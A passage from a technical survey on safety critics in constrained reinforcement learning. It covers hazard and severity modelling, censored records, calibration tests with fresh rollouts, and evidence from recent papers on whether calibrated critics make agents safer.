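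If the cause is visible, a state-dependent hazard is more useful. Suppose an agent has a 0.002 chance of entering the zone at each step outside it and a 0.9 chance of staying at each step inside. In the long run, it spends about 2% of its steps inside. Over 50 steps, an agent that starts outside has a 0.095 probability of at least one violation and an expected 0.81 violations. Using the long-run average as the hazard at every step would put the probability of at least one violation at 0.628. To get the correct values, the developer needs to model both how the agent enters and leaves the zone and its hazard in each state.

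Regression can estimate the expected count without such a model, although that count alone doesn't show whether violations cluster.

### How records end

Short records can understate danger. In a hopping task where episodes can end early, Eckel and colleagues found that TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB in the first third of training. But its episodes were much shorter, and its EMCC was higher (0.85 versus 0.76). Dividing violations by exposure helps, but the reason a record stopped also matters.

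A model that treats failures as missing data rather than as events will underestimate risk. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li and colleagues found a related error in contrastive reinforcement learning. If a robot falls after 10 safe steps, the training program draws all of that run's example goals from those 10 steps and gives them the same total weight as the goals from a 500-step run. At γ = 0.99, the first 10 steps contain only 9.6% of the discounted future, so the program inflates their contribution about tenfold. It barely changes the contribution of the 500-step run.

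Li and colleagues prove that this normalization can overestimate the value of an action but never underestimate it. Early in training, most runs end quickly, so the agent may learn to repeat the behavior that made it fall. They make two corrections:

- They weight each example's loss by the share of the discounted future that its run survived, such as 0.096 for the short run. This stops short runs from distorting what the critic learns about goals.
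- They add the logarithm of the predicted survival mass to the score that the policy maximizes. This lowers the score of actions that tend to lead to an early failure.

An ablation on Humanoid Goal, where a simulated humanoid must reach a target and stay there, suggests that the second correction matters far more. The results are average numbers of steps, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Method | Time at goal | Survival time |
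|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 13.8 | 113.9 |
| Weighted examples only | 28.3 | 146.1 |
| Survival term only | 288.7 | 397.0 |
| Both corrections | 297.0 | 413.4 |

In the main experiments, mean survival time rose in all twelve tasks. In Humanoid Big Pitfall, which adds hazard areas, it rose from 112 steps to 647. But the share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal at least once fell in five tasks, and in one maze it fell from 56% to 46%. Some of the added safety may therefore have made the agent less likely to reach difficult goals.

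A further test replaced the likelihood-based survival estimate with a bootstrapped one. Performance dropped substantially in Car Goal and Humanoid Goal, but the bootstrapped version remained competitive in the two tasks with a four-legged robot. This is some evidence for fitting survival directly. However, the bootstrapped version used clipped double-Q learning, which takes the lower of two predictions, so its pessimistic estimates may explain part of the drop. The test also measured only policy performance, not whether the survival estimates were calibrated.

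A time limit gives no information about risk if it is the same for every run. Treating it as a failure can greatly inflate the estimated hazard. With a true hazard of 0.001 per step and a limit of 100 steps, the estimate would be 0.0105, about ten times too high. Li and colleagues avoid this mistake. They suggest the censored likelihood as a future improvement to address the opposite mistake described earlier, counting every horizon beyond the limit as survived.

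Stops by a human operator are harder to handle because operators tend to step in when a robot looks unsafe. Suppose 10 of 100 robots start to wobble, and half of wobbling robots fall at the next step if nobody intervenes, so the true hazard for the group is 0.05. An operator stops eight of the wobbling robots, and one of the other two falls. The usual estimate is 1 fall among the 92 robots that continued, or 0.011.

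One remedy is to weight each remaining record by the inverse of its probability of continuing. The operator lets two in ten wobbling robots continue, so each of these two counts as five. The estimate becomes 5 falls among 100 robots, or 0.05. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring* (2026) uses such weights to evaluate a new policy from old records. Typical estimators ignore survival time after a record ends, so they underestimate survival, which is the opposite of the error in the robot example. The paper proves that its weighted estimators are unbiased, but such guarantees depend on knowing or correctly estimating the chance that a record continues. If the operator had stopped every wobbling robot, no weighting could recover the number that would have fallen.

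Including the wobble in the model's inputs also helps. Of the wobbling robots that continue, half fall, which is the correct next-step hazard. But a lead-time hazard predicted before the wobble began still needs the weights.

Regression has the same difficulties, though its corrections take a different form.

| Why the record ends | Hazard likelihood | Bootstrapped regression |
|---|---|---|
| A violation ends the task | record an event at that step | use only that step's cost as the target |
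| A time limit interrupts a continuing task | keep the safe steps and assume nothing about later ones | add the prediction for the next state |
| The task itself ends | allow no violations after the end | use only that step's cost and include the time left as an input |
| An operator stops a risky run | weight the records that continue, or include what the operator saw | add the prediction for the next state and include what the operator saw |

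The bootstrapped prediction in the last row is reliable only if similar runs sometimes continue. Regression on complete returns doesn't add a prediction, so it would also need weights.

### How hazard errors grow

A small error at each step can become a large error in the total. If a model predicts every hazard too high by 0.001, its discounted cost over n steps is too high by

0.001 × (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ).

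If a model overestimates the hazard by 0.001 at every step, then at γ = 0.99 the predicted cost return is too high by 0.04 over 50 steps and by close to 0.1 over a long horizon. The same absolute error matters more when violations are rare. Over a long horizon, it would raise the predicted cost return from 2.0 to 2.1 at a true hazard of 0.02, but from 0.01 to 0.11 at a true hazard of 0.0001. In the second case, a policy well within a budget of 0.05 would appear to be at more than twice the budget.

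Errors that vary independently from step to step largely cancel. If their standard deviation is 0.001, the standard deviation of the discounted total is only about 0.007. Errors that all steps share, such as a faulty correction for rebalanced data, therefore matter most. Estimating a shared hazard precisely also takes a lot of data. At a hazard of 0.02, a standard error of 0.001 requires about 20,000 independent steps, or roughly 200,000 steps if violations come in groups of ten, as in the earlier log.

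Bootstrapped regression shares this growth, as the previous section showed, but regression on complete cost returns does not.

An experiment by Milosevic and colleagues shows a multi-step error in a critic whose per-step probabilities of continuing come from a formula and so contain no fitting error. The critic uses bootstrapping to learn the chance of surviving until a random stop. For a simulated humanoid, it estimated this chance at 0.598, while test runs gave 0.691. In a constant-hazard model with γ = 0.99, these values correspond to hazards of about 0.0067 and 0.0045. However, the test runs used the policy without its usual random variation, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in behavior rather than critic error.

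### Graded costs

A hazard model predicts whether a violation will occur, not how bad it will be. When costs vary, it needs a *severity model*, which predicts the mean cost of a violation given that one occurs. If p(k) is again the overall probability of a violation at step k and m(k) is its mean severity, the expected discounted cost is

p(1) m(1) + γ p(2) m(2) + γ² p(3) m(3) + …

Hazard and severity have to refer to the same cases. Suppose a vehicle spends half its steps on fast roads, where the hazard is 0.01 and the mean severity is 10, and half in car parks, where the hazard is 0.03 and the mean severity is 1. The expected cost per step is (0.10 + 0.03)/2, or 0.065. Multiplying the average hazard, 0.02, by the average severity of the two settings, 5.5, gives 0.11, which is too high. Averaging severity over actual violations gives 3.25 and the correct overall cost, but using 3.25 for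 both settings makes fast roads look safer than car parks because their hazard is lower.

Severity models also have little data. In 100,000 steps at a hazard of 0.001, the model would have about 100 violations to learn from. If one violation in 100 is catastrophic, there is a 37% chance that the data contain no catastrophic ones.

Converting severity into a probability doesn't remove the need to model it. As the section on feasibility explained, the survival probability used by Milosevic and colleagues, S, can stay the same while expected cost grows without limit. It does limit the chance that the accumulated cost G reaches a given level b before the random stop:

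P(G ≥ b) ≤ (1 − S) / (1 − e^(−λb)).

With S = 0.90 and λ = 0.9, the chance of reaching a cost of 10 is at most about 0.10. But the bound doesn't show how far beyond 10 the cost might go.

The result also depends on λ, which sets how strongly severity reduces the probability of continuing. In HalfCheetah, where the cost limit was 25, raising λ from 0.005 to 0.05 cut the cost from 975 to 2.2 and the reward from 8,797 to 2,918. In CarButton, none of the five values tested gave both an acceptable cost and a useful reward. At λ = 0.1, for example, the cost and the reward were both zero.

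Regression needs no separate severity model, but it still has few severe examples to learn from, and a single very large cost can dominate its squared error.

### Policies that change after data collection

A lead-time hazard goes out of date when the policy changes. If the old policy had a hazard of 0.05 at every step and the current one has a hazard of 0.01, a model trained on the old runs predicts a long-run cost return of 5.0 at γ = 0.99, when the correct value is 1.0. If the new policy is riskier than the old one, the agent underestimates the danger instead.

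In survival reinforcement learning, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues store the time to the goal with each training example. That time depends on every action the old policy took before reaching the goal, so the label stays fixed as the policy changes. Li and colleagues' *Arrive and Survive* defines survival mass for the mixture of policies in the replay buffer, not for the current policy alone.

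Milosevic and colleagues instead store each step's reward and violations and calculate a new bootstrapped target each time they use the step. In their benchmark tests, the buffer held a million steps, the full length of the main training runs, so the earliest data was still available at the end. A bootstrapped cost critic can also use old steps, but it still needs data on the actions the current policy prefers. Regression on complete cost returns has the same problem as a lead-time hazard, because those returns also depend on the old policy's later actions.

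Developers can train the hazard model only on recent runs, but this leaves fewer violations to learn from. They can also weight old runs by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. Each run's weight is the product of the likelihood ratios at every step. If the new policy is 10% more likely to choose each recorded action, a 50-step run gets a weight of 117, and if it is 10% less likely, the weight is 0.005. A few runs can therefore dominate the estimate. Over five steps, the weights would be 1.6 and 0.59, so a short hazard forecast followed by a bootstrapped critic would need much milder corrections.

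## Whether a calibrated critic makes the agent safer

Experiments on safety critics usually count the agent's violations but don't measure the accuracy of the critic's predictions, so a method can look safer without evidence that its critic is more accurate. Better predictions also don't guarantee a safer agent, because some algorithms use the critic's absolute values while others use only the differences in value between actions.

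### Testing a critic with fresh rollouts

The direct test is to run the current policy and compare the recorded costs with the predictions.

1. Choose start states that the critic has not trained on. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) draws one random state from each recorded run and discards the rest of the run. This keeps the test cases independent, since neighboring states mostly repeat the same evidence.
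2. Let the current policy choose the first action, and store the critic's prediction for it. Randomly chosen actions would miss the underestimated ones that the policy tends to prefer.
3. Continue with the same policy for a fixed number of steps and record the quantity that the critic predicts, with the same discount factor.
4. Group the rollouts by predicted value, separately for each exposure length, and compare the average prediction with the average outcome. Errors at short and long exposures could otherwise cancel.

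*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) plots observed frequencies against grouped predictions, with confidence intervals from resampling the data. For safety, it proposes a one-sided standard in which events predicted to be safe with probability p should turn out safe at least that often. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so the critic could meet this standard and still fail an ordinary calibration test. But a critic that predicts certain failure everywhere would also meet the standard, and an agent limited to actions the critic rates as safe could not act at all.

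Published checks are usually coarser. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs the current policy for 100 episodes and compares their average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. In SAC-Lagrangian, a standard method, the critic severely underestimated cost, and the agent also satisfied its constraints poorly. Averaging can hide errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high in safe states and too low in dangerous ones.

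*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks a critic on a fixed data set by testing whether, among states with similar predictions, the average prediction matches the average bootstrapped target. The method then adjusts the predictions until they match. A critic can pass this check and still be wrong about later costs. Suppose state A costs 0.2 and leads to C, while B costs nothing and leads to D. The true future cost is 0 from C and 1 from D, but the critic predicts 0.5 for both. Ignoring discounting, its targets are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, and it passes if it predicts those values. The true costs are 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B, so the critic wrongly ranks A as more costly. Fresh rollouts from A and B would reveal the mistake.

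### Why a constant guess can look calibrated

Suppose half of the test states have a violation probability of 0.01 and the other half 0.18. If a critic predicts 0.095 for every state, all the states fall into one group, where the observed violation frequency is also 0.095. Its calibration error is therefore zero, even though it doesn't distinguish safe states from dangerous ones. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out the same problem in models that grade language models' answers, and they evaluate those models with the Brier score and log loss instead.

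The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a violation and the outcome, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the critic assigned to the actual outcome. On average, both scores are lowest when the critic predicts each state's true probability of a violation.

| Critic | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
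|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 for every state | 0 | 0.086 | 0.314 |
| True probability for each state | 0 | 0.079 | 0.264 |

The Brier scores are close because most of each score comes from randomness that no critic could predict. Log loss is more sensitive than the Brier score to violations that a critic had almost ruled out, as are the likelihoods used to fit hazards.

For a critic that predicts a cost return, mean squared error plays the role of the Brier score. Log loss requires a predicted distribution.

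### What the test costs

At a hazard of 0.001, the probability of a violation within 100 steps is 1 − 0.999^100, or 0.095. To estimate it to within 0.02 at 95% confidence, a developer needs

n = 1.96² × 0.095 × 0.905 / 0.02²,

which is about 830 rollouts, or roughly 80,000 steps. That covers one group of predictions at one exposure length. Five groups at three lengths would take about 12,000 rollouts if their probabilities were similar.

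With only 100 rollouts, the margin of error would be about 0.058. That is small enough to show that a critic's prediction of 0.5 is wrong, but not a prediction of 0.05. If none of the 100 rollouts contained a violation, the true probability of one could still be as high as 0.03.

Safer policies take more rollouts to test. For a violation probability of 0.005, a margin of error of 0.02 is too wide to be useful, and narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 19,100 rollouts. The results no longer apply when the policy changes. However, the same rollouts can test any number of critics for that policy, as long as those critics predict quantities that the rollouts record.

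### What each use requires

A filter that blocks actions whose predicted violation probability exceeds a fixed threshold needs those predictions to be accurate. If the threshold is 0.10 and the critic predicts half the true value for every action, the filter will allow actions with a true violation probability of up to 0.20, even though the critic ranks every action correctly.

A policy gradient depends on differences between actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, expresses the difference as a cost advantage,

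A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s),

where V_C(s) is the expected cost from the state when the policy chooses the action. A positive advantage means that the action costs more than the policy's average, so training should make it less likely.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that a constant offset in the critic's predictions does not change this gradient. The gradient averages Q_C(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's actions. Adding b to every prediction in a state adds b times the average of ∇log π(a|s). That average is zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities, which is always 1. The offset can differ between states, as long as it is the same for every action within a state.

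Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions with true costs of 2.0 and 2.5. A critic that predicts 1.0 and 1.5 is miscalibrated but gives the right gradient, because the difference between its predictions is correct. A critic that predicts 2.25 for both is calibrated for this policy but gives no gradient. For updating the policy, the cost-gradient error that Bethell and colleagues measured for their Uncertain Safety Critic is therefore more informative than a calibration score.

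In practice, a critic's errors are rarely constant offsets. The underestimation described in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* is a particular problem in high-cost regions, where it can shrink the differences between actions' predicted costs. Suppose a cautious action has a true cumulative cost of 1 and a risky one 5, but the critic predicts 1 and 2. If the risky action earns 3 more reward, a penalty weight λ of 1 should be enough to deter it, because the extra penalty is 4. With the critic's predictions, the extra penalty is only 1, so λ must exceed 3 before the policy prefers the cautious action.

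Developers can adjust λ using measured costs, as in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, so that the critic's cost estimates don't directly affect it. However, λ is a single number for all states, so raising it enough to compensate for an underestimate in one region will make the agent too cautious where the critic was right.

### Calibrating the threshold instead

A filter can also work with an uncalibrated score if developers set its threshold from observed violations. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes how to do this with conformal calibration. Developers take the danger scores of n held-out unsafe actions and use the k-th lowest as the threshold, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 199 unsafe actions and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the tenth lowest score, and a new unsafe action has a probability of at most 0.05 of scoring below it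 and getting through.

The filter's decisions depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would halve the threshold and leave the decisions unchanged. The guarantee requires that the score stays fixed and that new unsafe actions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A policy that learns to choose actions with low scores breaks the second condition. The 0.05 is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold may let more unsafe actions through.

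The guarantee limits the share of unsafe actions that the filter accepts, which differs from the share of accepted actions that are unsafe. If half of the proposed actions are unsafe and the filter accepts 5% of those and 50% of the safe ones, about 9% of the accepted actions are unsafe.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold while the agent operates. After each step, the method compares the learned safety value with its updated value at the next state and uses the gap to decide how readily to switch to a backup policy. This corrects for prediction errors, but the guarantee covers the average rate of actions that the learned value classes as unsafe, so it offers little assurance about real violations if that value misses a danger altogether.

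### Safe on average, unsafe in the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested whether more informative critics and stricter constraints could control an agent's worst episodes. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the budget.

The first experiment tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. The worst 10% of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On PointGoal1, CPO's mean cost of 19 was within the budget of 25, but its worst episodes averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods.

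Next, they tried four ways to tighten the constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and a button-pressing task.

| Constraint family | Change | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | a reachability critic determines when the policy pursues reward | 13 |
| Budget as state | the policy receives the unspent share of the budget as an input | 4 |
| Tail-driven penalty | the worst recent episodes raise λ | 12 |
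| Quantile critic | the critic predicts 32 quantiles, and the policy is penalized for the highest | 9 |

None of the 17 PointGoal1 policies with comparable test results, including one unconstrained reference, was tail-safe. As the penalties increased, return fell toward zero, but the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130.

This result is evidence against the idea that a richer critic is enough to make the agent safer, but it doesn't show that calibration is useless. Tetteh and Fleming did not report how well the quantiles matched observed costs. They trained each configuration only once, and they say that they did not isolate the cause of the result. The critic also predicted discounted costs from each state onward, while the test used undiscounted costs over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a violation 500 steps away would barely affect even perfectly calibrated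 quantiles.

Updating λ from measured costs did not solve the problem either. The tail-driven family used the ten most recent episodes, and the worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode, so the signal is very noisy. In a separate test with a simulated four-legged robot, adjusting λ in response to costs produced a final policy with a return of −628, whereas a fixed λ averaged 2,656. The version with the adjusted λ had only one training run.

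The navigation tasks may have been the obstacle to safety. On three of the four tasks with a speed limit, the researchers' method, OQ-SAC, was tail-safe in every training run, and on the fourth it was tail-safe in four of five runs. On the two tasks where they removed its parts one at a time, a version that penalized only the mean predicted cost was also tail-safe. Episodes that were both safe and rewarding were common in the speed-limit tasks but rare in navigation. On the button task, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes stayed within the budget. If a policy can seldom be both safe and rewarding, more accurate predictions may clarify the trade-off without making the agent safer.

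### FOCAL's "hazard critic"

Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, learns from fixed data sets and includes a hazard critic. Despite its name, the critic estimates a reachability value, like those in the section on feasibility, not the probability of a violation at the next step. The constraint margin is −1 in a safe state and 25 in an unsafe one, and an action counts as feasible if the critic's value for it is at most zero.

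That scale affects how much risk the zero threshold allows. Because the critic fits an average by squared error, an action with probability p of an immediate violation, and no danger otherwise, gets a value of about −1 + 26γp. At γ = 0.99, the value is positive if p exceeds 0.039, so an action with a 3% chance of an immediate violation would still count as feasible. Changing the 25 would move this cut-off.

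To check the classifications, Keswani and colleagues labeled each step of the test episodes afterward, marking it unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode. Three tasks had violations. The last column below was calculated for this report from the paper's other figures.

| Task | Unsafe steps classed as feasible | Safe steps classed as infeasible | "Feasible" steps that were safe | All steps that were safe |
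|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% | 86.5% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% | 83.8% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% | 73.7% |

The critic's 94.4% accuracy on DroneRun is only 7.9 points above the 86.5% that labeling every step feasible would score. The critic is informative, but it missed about a quarter of the unsafe steps. Some of these misses may not be critic errors, since the hindsight label also depends on what the policy did next. A feasible state can still precede a violation if the policy later makes a mistake.

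FOCAL nevertheless kept its average cost within the limit on every task in the benchmark. An average limit permits some violations, so a critic with these error rates can be good enough for that limit but not for a rule that forbids any violation. Keswani and colleagues do not claim that FOCAL is safe at every state.

Another test held the critics fixed and compared FOCAL's gradient update with advantage-weighted regression, which trains the policy to copy recorded actions, with weights that grow exponentially with each action's estimated advantage. On two tasks, advantage-weighted regression exceeded the cost limit at several points in training, while FOCAL's update stayed below it. The accompanying analysis suggests that this is because the exponential weights amplify errors in the advantage estimates. If the error is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to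 the temperature setting τ, the weight's standard deviation is 2.2 times its correct value. Doubling the error raises this to 54 times, but only doubles the corresponding bound for FOCAL's update. Practical versions of advantage-weighted regression, including the one tested, cap the weights, which limits the variation but introduces bias. The same critic can therefore lead to different levels of safety depending on the policy update.

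### Certified Safety Curation

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses a score with no natural units and calibrates a threshold for it after training. The score comes from comparisons of short clips, each labeled only with which clip is safer. Adding a constant to every state's score would leave these comparisons unchanged, so the score doesn't measure how much cost a run will incur.

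The method averages the score over each recorded run, keeps the runs above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them. It sets the threshold using 200 randomly chosen runs, which an evaluator labels unsafe if they exceeded their cost budget and safe otherwise. It starts with the highest-scoring 15% of runs, which contain about 30 of the labeled ones. If at most about four of those are unsafe, it can reject the hypothesis that more than 25% of the selection is unsafe. It then tries lower thresholds until the test fails. The probability of accepting a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%.

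This guarantee covers the training data, not the policy. The policies met the cost budget on 12 of 15 tasks, but the program could certify a selection on only four. When it can't certify one, it falls back on a cautious selection and reports that it has no certificate. In the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well below the limit, but the resulting policy had a cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even a policy that imitated only runs within the budget had a cost of 37.

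Keeping the chance of a false certificate below the 10% limit doesn't guarantee that most certificates are correct. On the Ant task, fewer than 1% of simulated label draws produced a certificate, but all of those certificates were wrong. The overall chance of a false certificate was low only because certificates were rare.

Another experiment by Haroon and Fleming tests more directly whether accuracy makes an agent safer. They used advantage-weighted regression to train policies on nine tasks with either their learned score, the exact cost of each step or the exact discounted future cost. Neither exact value did better than the learned score on any task. On all five speed-limit tasks, the learned score produced a safe policy while at least one exact value did not, with costs as high as 235 against a budget of 20. They think this happened because the learned score spreads a rare cost over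 neighboring states, and because the update reweights single actions when safety depends on whole maneuvers. Exact values therefore did not make this type of policy update safe, though they might help in a filter.

Selecting better data had a clearer effect. CDT, an established method that learns from the cost of every step, exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two navigation tasks. After retraining on certified selections from those tasks and two others, it was safe in all 36 runs.

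### An experiment that would settle the question

To test whether calibration itself helps, researchers would have to change only the critic's training target and likelihood. The studies above either change the data, the penalty or the policy update along with the critic, or don't measure calibration. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, critic errors and violations both fell, but the second policy had also changed the training data.

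Agnihotri and Kapoor's work on language models suits this question because they trained the same small model on mathematics problems with the same settings and changed only the reward. They compared a calibrated judge with an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model, using a random reward as the floor and the correct answers as the ceiling. The calibrated judge's calibration error was about half that of the ordinary one (0.074 against 0.141). The trained model scored 76.8% with the calibrated judge and 75.5% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The difference may be small partly because training used only the differences among eight answers to the same problem, and in 57% of cases all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Both researchers work for the company that built the calibrated judge.

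For safety critics, a good starting point would be a task that ends at the first violation, where the additive and stopping targets are equal. Four critics could share one network and one data set:

| | Observed outcomes as targets | Bootstrapped targets |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | regression on complete returns | standard safety critic |
| Likelihood | censored hazard, summed analytically | cross-entropy on the stopping target |

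Comparing the rows would show the effect of the likelihood, and comparing the columns would show the effect of bootstrapping. The hazard model needs one output per lead time, so the networks could match only approximately. The data should come from a fixed log at first, since agents that collect their own data soon have different data sets. The critics would predict the same policy's costs only if that policy had also produced the log. Later rounds could let each agent collect its own data, to show whether any advantage lasts.

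Each critic should then be tested in a filter, in a policy gradient with λ set by predicted cost, and in one with λ set by measured cost. A useful control is to add a constant to one critic's predictions. If the algebra above holds in practice, the constant will change the number of violations with the filter and with λ set by predicted cost, but not with λ set by measured cost.

The results should include the Brier score and log loss on fresh rollouts, violations per step of exposure, and reward, since an agent can avoid violations by standing still. An experiment needs about 430 test episodes per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05. Variation between training runs makes the difference harder to detect. If the violation probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, each method would need six or seven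 training runs even with unlimited test episodes. Many comparisons in this field use three or fewer runs per method.
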